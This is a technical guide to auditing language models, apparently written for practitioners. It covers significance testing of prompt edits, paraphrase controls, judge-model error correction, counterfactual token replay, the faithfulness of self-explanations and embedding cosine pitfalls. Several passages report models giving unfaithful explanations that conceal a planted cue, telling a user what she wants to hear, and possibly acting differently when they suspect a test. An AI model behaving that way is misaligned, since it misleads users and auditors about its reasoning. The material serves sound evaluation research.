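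The pipeline calculates the original rate from the same 30 responses in which it first detected the behavior. Behaviors that happened to be frequent in that batch are more likely to be detected, so their rates will tend to fall in the next batch regardless of the edit. This can't explain a fall from 26 to 1, but it could account for part of a smaller one. An auditor can easily avoid the problem by sampling the original prompt again before testing any edits.

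### Testing many edits

The usual threshold for significance is a p-value below 0.05, which accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each test. An auditor who edits 20 irrelevant words one at a time will find about one false cause on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of finding at least one false cause would be 64%. In practice, the tests share the same sample of outputs from the original prompt, so an unusual sample can make many edits with no effect look effective at once.

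The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. A drop from 24 to 12 in 30 has a p-value of 0.003, so it would narrowly miss the new threshold, while the renaming of `max` and `min` would easily pass. The correction makes real effects harder to detect, and Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, suggest taking more samples to compensate. Another option is to screen all the words with fewer samples, then retest only the promising ones on new samples of both prompts.

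A search with a fixed cutoff has the same problem even if it never calculates a p-value. PCE-1, the word-masking algorithm of Goethals and colleagues, keeps any word whose removal takes the count below 5 in 10. If the true rate is 60% and no word matters, each word still has a 17% chance of being kept, which gives about three false explanations for a 20-word prompt.

### Paraphrases as a control

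Even a difference that passes these tests may come from the change in wording rather than the factor the auditor meant to change. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) attributes more of the variation in models' raw token scores to the template around a question than to the question itself. On *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores the novelty of imagined alien creatures, rewording affected Mistral Large 4 the most. Its average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six versions of one short prompt, though some of that range may be chance because each version had only 10 responses.

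Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, use meaning-preserving paraphrases as a control. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer changed in 14.9% of cases, compared with 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The difference is well within chance, so the 14.9% figure alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender.

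The paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit under study. In tests on medical triage questions, raising the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60% raised the share of changed answers from 6% to 14% for one question and from 5% to 13% for another. Comparing a one-word edit with a heavy paraphrase would therefore understate the edit's effect, and comparing a long edit with a light paraphrase would overstate it.

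Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to re-examine a study that had reported that patients' gender and writing style affected triage. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for adding expressive language and all on the smaller of two Llama models. Repeated sampling without paraphrases would not have been enough. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit produced more change than rerunning the same prompt, but in 12 of those 14 it produced no more change than paraphrasing.

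The method can detect real effects. After a gender swap, the answer to "Is this patient male?" changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more than after a paraphrase. Raising the patient's age by one year had almost no effect on the answer. An auditor can include both an edit that should change the answer and one that should not, because a test that misses an obvious effect cannot support a finding of no effect.

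Counting changed answers ignores their direction. If a name swap turns 10 acceptances into rejections and 10 rejections into acceptances, 20 answers change but the acceptance rate does not. If all 20 change from acceptance to rejection, the rate falls. Yang and colleagues therefore use a regression when they expect an effect in a particular direction. On short professional biographies, changing the subject's gender to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of choosing "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, although the share of changed answers exceeded the paraphrase baseline by only 0.7 percentage points. The model usually favored one answer so strongly that this shift rarely changed its choice. For a hiring audit, the corresponding control is to measure how far paraphrases move the rejection rate in either direction.

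No paraphrase is certain to preserve meaning. In one CHIVE investigation, Karvonen and colleagues found that the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" led a model to turn a comedy into a story of psychological decline, while "I love being accepted" kept it a comedy. The two phrases look like paraphrases, but "hooked" may suggest addiction. If control paraphrases contain such differences, they raise the baseline that the edit under study must exceed and may hide a real effect. A result no larger than the paraphrase baseline therefore does not rule out that the factor has an influence.

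### Errors in the scoring

A scoring model also makes mistakes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the rate that an auditor will measure as

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Here $\theta$ is the true behavior rate, $q_1$ is the share of responses with the behavior that the scorer marks "yes", and $q_0$ is the share of responses without it that the scorer marks "no". If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the same for both prompts, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $q_1 + q_0 - 1$. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.8$, the scorer would understate a true drop of 84 points as 59, but it would not show a difference where there was none.

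A scorer that is more accurate on one prompt's outputs than on the other's can produce a measured difference even when the behavior hasn't changed. For example, two versions of a hiring prompt might both have a true rejection rate of 30%, and the scorer might catch 90% of the rejections in each. If it also mislabels 5% of non-rejections as rejections for one version and 20% for the other, the measured rejection rates will be 30.5% and 41%.

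The function example may have this problem, because the scoring question refers to "the 'max' parameter", which no longer exists after the renaming. A scorer that took the question literally would answer "no" for some wrong responses. It must also answer "no" if a response gives no range at all. The result for `upper` and `lower` is reassuring, because the scorer still marked the mistake in 57% of responses without either original name. Reading the 30 responses to the renamed script would show whether the scorer missed any mistakes.

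To correct the rates, an auditor can have people label some outputs from each prompt and estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ separately for the two sets. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) then recovers the true rate by solving the equation above for $\theta$:

$$\theta = \frac{p - (1 - q_0)}{q_1 - (1 - q_0)}$$

The correction becomes unstable if the scorer is little better than guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero. It is still needed when the scorer agrees closely with human labels. In simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), tests on uncorrected scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels. The scorer's instructions should stay the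 same throughout, since *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows that rewording them can change the verdicts.

### Settings that change between runs

Both sets of outputs should come from the same system, which is hard to ensure. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt can produce different outputs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of this to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding then makes the totals differ slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen. A fixed random seed doesn't prevent this. Hardware also matters. In tests for *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), token probabilities generally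 varied more between runs on four graphics processors than on two.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that a provider may also replace a model without changing its name. If an auditor samples the original prompt on Monday and the edited one on Friday, an update on Wednesday could look like an effect of the edit. Alternating the two prompts within one session exposes both to the same changes. Some providers return a system fingerprint, a code that helps users notice changes in the system, and the auditor should save it with each output.

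### Comparing whole distributions of outputs

A behavior rate covers only what the auditor thought to define. Rauba and colleagues test whether an edit changed the meaning of the outputs in any way:

1. Sample the same number of outputs from each prompt.
2. Convert every output to an embedding and compute the similarity of pairs. One list contains pairs of outputs from the original prompt, and the other contains pairs with one output from each prompt. With 30 outputs per prompt, the lists have 435 and 900 entries.
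3. Measure how much the two lists differ with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero if their distributions are identical.
4. Shuffle all the outputs, divide them at random into two groups and recompute the divergence. Repeat this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles with a divergence at least as large as the real one.

They tested this by adding an instruction to act in a certain role to a healthcare question. For GPT-4, "comedian" gave a divergence of 0.32, which was significant, and "doctor" gave 0.22, which was not. The divergence is hard to interpret without the shuffles, because random variation alone can produce a sizable value. Across eight roles and nine models, 18 of 72 results were significant at the 5% level. If no role had any effect, three or four would be expected by chance.

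A significant result shows that the outputs shifted, but not how, so the auditor still has to read them or define a behavior and measure its rate. A nonsignificant result means only that the test detected no clear shift in the embeddings. Two hiring recommendations that differ only by the word "not" may have similar embeddings despite opposite decisions. Rauba and colleagues also found that the p-values and effect sizes depend on the choice of embedding model.

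### Replaying the same random draws

To find out whether the particular run that rejected Anna would have accepted Thomas, an analyst has to reuse that run's random draws. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this by writing the choice of each token as

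$$\text{token} = \arg\max_t \,(\log p_t + u_t)$$

The model assigns each token $t$ a probability $p_t$, and $u_t$ is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution. Taking the token with the largest sum $\log p_t + u_t$ selects each token with the same probability as ordinary sampling. After an edit, the probabilities change but the values of $u_t$ stay the same. Suppose that token A had a probability of 60%, token B had 40%, and the draws selected A. If the edit raises A to 70%, the same draws will select A again.

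Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator for each token as the model generates text. If they reused only the initial seed, an edit that changed the number of tokens could give later tokens different random draws. Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished text and infer draws that could have produced it.

In one example, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everything. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue. The story diverged after a few words when the model sampled with new random draws. When it reused the original draws, the story stayed the same until the island came into view, then ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. Under this model of sampling, the name change caused the new ending.

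Replaying draws can also reveal effects that don't appear in group averages. Chatzi and colleagues had the same model invent census records for 114 people, and the median income was the same for men and women. They then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same draws. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell after the change, while most women's stayed the same or rose.

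These answers depend on an assumption that no amount of sampling can test, because a different sampling rule could leave every token's probability unchanged but produce a different counterfactual text. The method is also open to Pona and colleagues' objection that it favors the original token even when that token's meaning has changed. It requires the model's token probabilities and control over the sampling, so it is mainly an option for open-weight models.

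Sharing random draws can also reduce the number of samples needed to compare behavior rates reliably. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that it can do so when comparing two models. The same should hold for two versions of a prompt, as long as their outputs tend to vary together. This use does not depend on the untestable assumption, because each prompt's behavior rate is the same under any rule that preserves the token probabilities.

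## Testing a model's own explanation of its answer

The easiest way to explain an answer is to prompt the model for its reasons. A model may generate its reasoning before the answer, called chain of thought, or a justification afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. Both are sampled text and may be unfaithful. However, an explanation usually implies something about how the model would respond to other prompts, and an auditor can test that. If the screening model's explanation for rejecting Anna is that she has only one year of experience, the rejection rate should fall when the auditor edits her application to show ten.

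### Planting a cue

An auditor rarely knows in advance what drives a model's answer, but can add a cue to the prompt that probably will. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by one of the options. The auditor runs the prompt with and without the cue, then reads the explanations that accompany the suggested answer. If the cue changed the answer but the explanation gives only other reasons, the explanation is unfaithful.

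Hase and Potts credit Turpin and colleagues with drawing wide attention to this problem in 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that models selectively interpret the evidence in a prompt to reach conclusions that seem predetermined.

In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and says she thinks it wasn't. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answers no, but it answers yes when her opinion is removed from the prompt. In its reasoning, the model mentions her opinion but justifies the answer by saying that eating the donut was a minor matter. A keyword search for the cue (her opinion) would pass this explanation, so the scorer has to check whether the explanation gives the cue as a reason for the answer.

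The test also needs cases where the cue agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway. Karvonen and colleagues used moral dilemmas in which the user states an opinion, with equal numbers of cases where the opinion changed the verdict and where it didn't. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 the dilemmas and another model's verdicts and asked it to explain the verdicts. It attributed every verdict to the user's opinion, so it was right only in the half where the opinion mattered. Explanations that always cite the cue are as uninformative as explanations that never do, so an auditor should report separately how often they cite it when it mattered and when it didn't.

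### Predicting the model from its explanation

A planted cue tests an explanation on one edit that the auditor chose. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed a broader test called counterfactual simulatability, which measures how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's output on edited inputs. The observer reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answers to related questions. If the explanation implies nothing about a question, the observer skips it. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct:

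$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}]$$

Here $C^*$ is the set of related questions that the observer did not skip, $h(x')$ is the observer's prediction for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer. The term in the sum is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An auditor then asks it four more questions:

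| Question | Answer the explanation implies | Model's answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Can ostriches fly? | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Can bats fly? | None | Yes | Skipped |

Precision is 1 in 3, although the model answered every question correctly. Its explanation was too broad to describe how it answers questions about birds.

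An explanation can also be factually correct and still mislead readers about how the model will answer related questions. GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca, and explained that people in a Muslim-majority country don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered no.

An explanation could achieve high precision by applying only to near copies of the original question. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, which is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in $C^*$, so an explanation that applies to more varied questions scores higher.

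On multi-step yes-or-no questions, precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were not clearly better than those written afterward. Precision also had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (about 0.01 to 0.02), so a plausible explanation is not necessarily a faithful one. To check the measure, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

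### When a model writes its own counterfactual

A user can also ask a model what would have had to be different for its answer to change, which is the kind of explanation that Wachter and colleagues' hypothetical bank gave. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*) tested seven models on tasks simple enough to find the true answer to that question. In one task, the model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. The researchers ran every model on all 1,920 combinations, so they knew exactly where its prediction changed. They then asked each model to edit each input so that its prediction would flip, and tested the edited input in a new conversation, where the model could not see its earlier answer.

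On the income task, an average of 97% of these edits flipped the prediction, but they were usually larger than necessary. The problem was worse on a task about house prices. When OpenAI's o3 had to edit a house it priced below $1.5 million so that it would price it above that amount, 46% of its edits produced the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such an edit is valid but gives almost no information about where the model's decision boundary lies.

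When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would flip the income prediction, the share of edits that flipped it fell to 36%, because most were now too small. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest working edit only 15% of the time. In a hiring system, an applicant could be told that one more year of experience would be enough, then be rejected again a year later.

Unstable predictions don't explain these failures. The researchers reworded the income prompt in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording.

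*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion weights. The models edited film reviews and pairs of sentences to flip their own classifications. Model size was the strongest determinant of success, and each doubling was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked. That trend can't continue for long because the share can't exceed 100%. The study also covers only the older LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families.

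By contrast, the earlier study by Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success. Their smallest model had 27 billion weights, however, so they did not test smaller models, where size may matter most. Their tasks were also stricter because they knew the smallest edit that would have worked, while Kalyvas and colleagues measured only how much of the original text remained. Replacing "terrible" with "great" would flip almost any model's rating of a film review, so some of the improvement with size may come from a better understanding of reviews rather than better self-knowledge. An auditor could check this by having a different model write the edits.

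Prompting can make these explanations look better without making them more faithful. In one condition, Kalyvas and colleagues told the model to identify the key evidence for its prediction before editing the text. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with passages human annotators had marked as important, but they flipped the prediction less often.

### Evidence that self-explanations help

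Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They wanted a test that does not depend on tricking the model, because newer models follow planted cues less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. They also wanted a baseline, because an observer can often predict a model's answer to a related question without any explanation, so precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation adds.

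They converted rows from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, employee turnover and moral dilemmas, into questions with two possible answers. For each question they found another row that differed in at most two features, which gave 7,000 pairs. Eighteen models answered and explained themselves. Five other models then predicted each answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The main measure is normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

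$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has delivered 6 of the 20 points that were available, so the NSG is 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%). For the best models, explanations eliminated about a third of the prediction errors. Average NSG by subject ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

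Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the genders.

Variation in the model's answers between runs causes only some of the errors. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78%, compared with 36% with explanations.

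Mayne and colleagues caution that NSG is an average, so it may not give enough assurance where a single failure would be serious. Their main tests cover only structured data with two possible answers. Stronger predictors might benefit more from the explanations or need them less. The models also had no obvious incentive to hide their reasons, and it is unknown whether the results would hold for a model that had one.

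### Why the results differ

The two studies led by Mayne are compatible because they test different things. A model can write a minimal counterfactual only if it can identify the exact point at which its prediction changes. An explanation that age raised the estimated risk may be enough to help an observer, even if the model could not identify the age at which its answer would change.

The choice of counterfactuals also affects the result. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) kept the explanations the same and varied the follow-up questions. Some questions were edits that replaced words with related ones, changed "all" to "some", reversed an assumption or added background facts. Language models wrote the others freely. No type of question consistently showed the largest benefit.

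The accuracy gained from explanations also depended on the observer, averaging about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. When the follow-up question included background facts, the stronger model had less room to improve because it was already right 63% of the time without an explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker one. Explanations also helped the human participants predict more accurately.

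Mayne and colleagues describe several ways to choose counterfactuals badly. Changing one feature at a time doesn't test whether the explanation captures how features interact. Inserting random words produces text that no user would write. If the new question is too far from the original, the observer needs facts that aren't in the explanation. For example, a model might justify its answer that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict the model's answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer would also need the model's estimate of the bill's weight.

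On the open-ended prompts collected with CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues found that ordinary self-explanations gave observers no benefit. They suggest that this may differ from the positive results because of the type of task. A patient record has a few named features, so an explanation that mentions two of them covers many of the possible edits. A long conversation has many more possible causes, and an explanation can easily miss the one that an edit changes.

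An auditor should therefore choose the edits before reading any explanations and draw them from real inputs to the system. For the hiring model, these could be pairs of real applications that differ in one or two details. The auditor should also report the observer's accuracy without explanations, since the observer may score almost as high without them.

### Training models to report their reasons

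Counterfactual tests can also provide training data. Hase and Potts use them to train a model's written reasoning:

1. The model answers a question with a cue and again without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the first answer and its reasoning and predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, with up to 10 attempts to make the simulator predict correctly.
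4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the original, misleading reasoning less likely.

The training rewards a model for reporting when a cue influenced it, but does not discourage it from following the cue. After training, gpt-oss-120b wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes. It then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The woman still gets the same flattering answer, but anyone who reads the reasoning can see why the model gave it.

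With planted cues, the headline gain was 35 points on a measure called the G-mean:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

Recall is the share of real cue effects that the simulator detects from the reasoning, and specificity is the share of unaffected answers that it correctly identifies. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because the cues often have no effect. One set of cues changed 16% of answers, so a simulator that never reported an effect would be 84% accurate, but its recall, and therefore its G-mean, would be zero. On a set of logic questions, training raised recall from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. Instructions were much less effective than training, and even the best prompt left Qwen3-235B 25 points below the trained version.

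Gains were much smaller for other kinds of edits. When Hase and Potts trained and tested on more general counterfactuals, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely, accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from more predictable answers, because an observer who never saw the reasoning improved as well. Training on planted cues did not carry over to general counterfactuals, or vice versa. Training on planted cues also did little for cues that argue against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. The G-mean for these rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an option. A high score on one type of cue is therefore weak evidence that a model reports its reasons well in general.

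Training on the varied experiments from CHIVE generalized more widely. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations and trained it to predict, yes or no, whether a particular edit would change its behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Both models improved on new conversations, including some from a different source, and came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript to work from.

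Both models also improved at judging the effect of planted cues, which the training did not target. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that removing the cue would change its answer. After training, it detected 82% of real effects on the moral dilemmas, with 9% false alarms. The larger model still rarely reported an effect, detecting only 11% of real effects on the dilemmas, with no false alarms.

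Training the models to write full explanations helped weaker observers predict the models' behavior, but it made the strongest observers less accurate because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Answering a yes-or-no question about a named edit is easier than writing a full explanation, since the model doesn't have to find the cause itself.

Training can also change the behavior that a model is learning to describe, so the training labels may go out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behavior while penalizing changes in that behavior, but some changes still occurred. Where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model described its new behavior in 79% of cases on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgments and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty,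 its explanations matched the original behavior better than the new behavior. Developers may therefore not need to collect new labels throughout training, as long as the model's behavior stays close to what the old labels describe.

### Whether models know themselves better than others do

A model trained on data about its own behavior might predict that behavior well because it has learned general patterns that any model could learn from the same data. Or it might have privileged access, meaning that it can use information about its internal state that an outside observer lacks. The usual test trains two models on the same data about one of them, then compares their predictions about that model.

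Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict simple properties of their own short answers, such as the second letter. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own answers better than the other model did (49.4% against 36.6% for GPT-4o's answers), so the advantage can't be due to one model being better at prediction in general. This advantage disappeared when the models predicted whether hints or questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway their answers. The models also failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of a story's main character. By contrast, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found a large advantage when Qwen3-8B predicted how removing a hint would change its answer.

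| Study | What the models predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Simple properties of Llama 3.1 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether hints or follow-up questions would sway Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Li and colleagues | How removing a hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
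| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether varied prompt edits would change behavior | No advantage | Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in both directions |

Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of models as Li and colleagues and are unsure why their result differs. Privileged access may be a fragile effect, or a model may need more data on such varied edits before any inside knowledge gives it an advantage.

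Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations had a small advantage over another model's, even without special training. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could also supply.

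Editing the prompt and rerunning the model is more reliable than asking the model what would happen. Self-reports would be most valuable for questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test but didn't say so. But in those cases, an auditor has no measured outcome to check the report against.

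## Measuring similarity and association between embeddings

Prompt edits and self-explanations work with text. An auditor who can also obtain embeddings can check whether a model represents two inputs as similar, or whether its vector for "Anna" is closer to "nurse" than to "engineer". The calculations are short, but the results depend heavily on which vectors the auditor compares and how.

### Choosing and pooling embeddings

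| Embedding | What it represents | Effect of context |
|---|---|---|
| Row of the token table | One token | None, since the row is the same in every prompt |
| Hidden state | One position in one prompt, at one layer | Reflects the text up to that position |
| Vector from an embeddings service | A whole text, as the service's own model represents it | Reflects the whole text |

Vectors from an embeddings service describe a chatbot's answers, not the chatbot itself, because the same answers typed by a person would get the same vectors.

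The token table is the simplest source of embeddings for single words, but it has no row for a word that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. Rare names are more likely to be split, so an analysis limited to whole-word tokens may leave out many of the names being audited.

A language model computes each hidden state from only the text up to that position, so the hidden state at "Anna" in the first line of an application can't reflect the work experience listed below it. An auditor who wants to know how the model represents the whole application should use the hidden state at the last position before the answer.

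Another option is pooling, which combines the vectors from all positions into one, usually by averaging. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) compared averaging with taking the maximum in each dimension and with using only the last token's vector. Averaging worked best for their purpose, but it dilutes local differences. In an 800-token application, a change confined to one token's vector moves the average by only 1/800 of the change's size.

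With 30 layers and three pooling methods, there are 90 possible analyses, so the auditor should choose the layer and pooling method before looking at the results, or choose them using separate data.

### Cosine similarity and its traps

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so their lengths don't affect it. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

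The main problem with cosine similarity is that it depends on the position of the origin. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), whose similarity is 0.96, although the distance between them hasn't changed. Even the opposite vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a similarity of 0.94 after the same shift.

Real embeddings often have such a shift. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured the average cosine between 2,000 random final-layer vectors from several older models. It was 0.82 for BERT and 0.997 for GPT-2, so a similarity of 0.99 between two words in GPT-2 would be slightly below average. Researchers call this crowding anisotropy and first described the vectors as lying in a narrow cone. According to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), later work found that token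 embeddings spread fairly evenly around their own center, but that this center lies far from zero. A simple check for anisotropy is to average the cosine over many random pairs at the chosen layer, as *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) does with 10,000 pairs.

The standard remedy is centering, which subtracts the average vector from every vector before computing cosines. The average has to come from a large and varied sample. For example, the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4) become opposites, with a similarity of −1, if an auditor centers them on their own average. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves the general rule: if $K$ vectors centered on their own average have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is always $-1/(K-1)$. For 100 vectors that is about −0.01, whatever the vectors represent. An average near zero after centering therefore doesn't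 show that the remaining similarities are meaningful.

Comparing the similarities with human judgments gives better evidence. Ono and colleagues whitened the vectors, which centers them and also rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. On a standard list of word pairs rated by people, whitening raised the rank correlation between GPT-2's cosines and the ratings from 0.26 to 0.62. But it lowered BERT's correlation on sentence pairs from 0.63 to 0.58.

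Word frequency also affects cosine similarity. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression in which each doubling of a word's frequency lowered the similarity between two uses with the same meaning by about 0.01. Comparisons between groups of names should therefore use names of similar frequency.

A more basic objection is that the cosine between two embeddings can be arbitrary, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They study recommender models that predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of two vectors. Suppose that two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. If we halve the second number in every item's vector and double it in every user's, all the predictions stay the same, but the two items become (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), with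 a cosine of 0.6. One common training objective favors neither version, so the cosine between items depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In an extreme case, rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0 without changing any prediction.

Their proof covers linear models, and a second training objective they examine gives unique cosines. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them. The concern is reasonable for language models, whose last step also uses dot products to score the possible next tokens. An auditor should test cosine on pairs whose similarity is already known before relying on it to measure similarity of meaning in a given model.

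### Directions built from word pairs

Cosine similarity doesn't show in what respect two words are alike. To measure one quality, an analyst can build a direction from pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel". Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compute it as

$$d = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{a_j^+ - a_j^-}{\|a_j^+ - a_j^-\|}$$

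Here $a_j^+$ and $a_j^-$ are the vectors for the two words in pair $j$, and $N$ is 10. Subtracting one word from the other cancels any shift they share, and averaging over ten pairs reduces the influence of other differences between the words. The cosine between $d$ and the vector for "winter" measures how strongly the word is associated with kindness or cruelty in the model's token table.

Kozlowski and colleagues did this for 301 words on 28 scales and compared the results with survey ratings from 1,750 people in the US. In three Gemma-3 models, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the scale. Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion weights showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

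The 28 scales overlapped a great deal. Three dimensions accounted for 40 to 55% of the variation across them, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. The first dimension was roughly good versus bad, so a name's score toward "foolish" on a foolish–wise scale may only reflect a general lean toward "bad". An auditor should measure the name on several other scales before concluding that the model associates it with foolishness.

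The overlap also affects what the model writes. When the researchers moved a word's vector toward "beautiful", the model became more likely to call the word kind. Such side effects were larger for pairs of scales whose directions had a higher cosine, reaching about 10 percentage points for the closest pairs in the smallest model.

Whitening reduced the average correlation with the survey by about 20%, which seems to conflict with its benefits in GPT-2. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that people's ratings overlap in the same way as the model's scales, so removing the overlap removes real information. They also used token tables, whereas the vectors in GPT-2's final layer were so crowded together that almost any correction would have helped. Centering is a reasonable default, and an auditor who also whitens should report both results.

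Two sets of words can also be related without sharing a direction. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 words for states of water, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", with temperatures in degrees. In Gemma-2-2b, the step from icy to boiling water and the step from 1 to 100 °C pointed in almost unrelated directions, and the average cosine for such pairs of steps was 0.07. The researchers then measured how similar the steps within each set were to one another. The rank correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.62, compared with 0.31 when they shuffled the labels. The shuffled figure is well above zero because two steps that share an endpoint are similar in any case, so comparing 0.62 with zero would have exaggerated the match.

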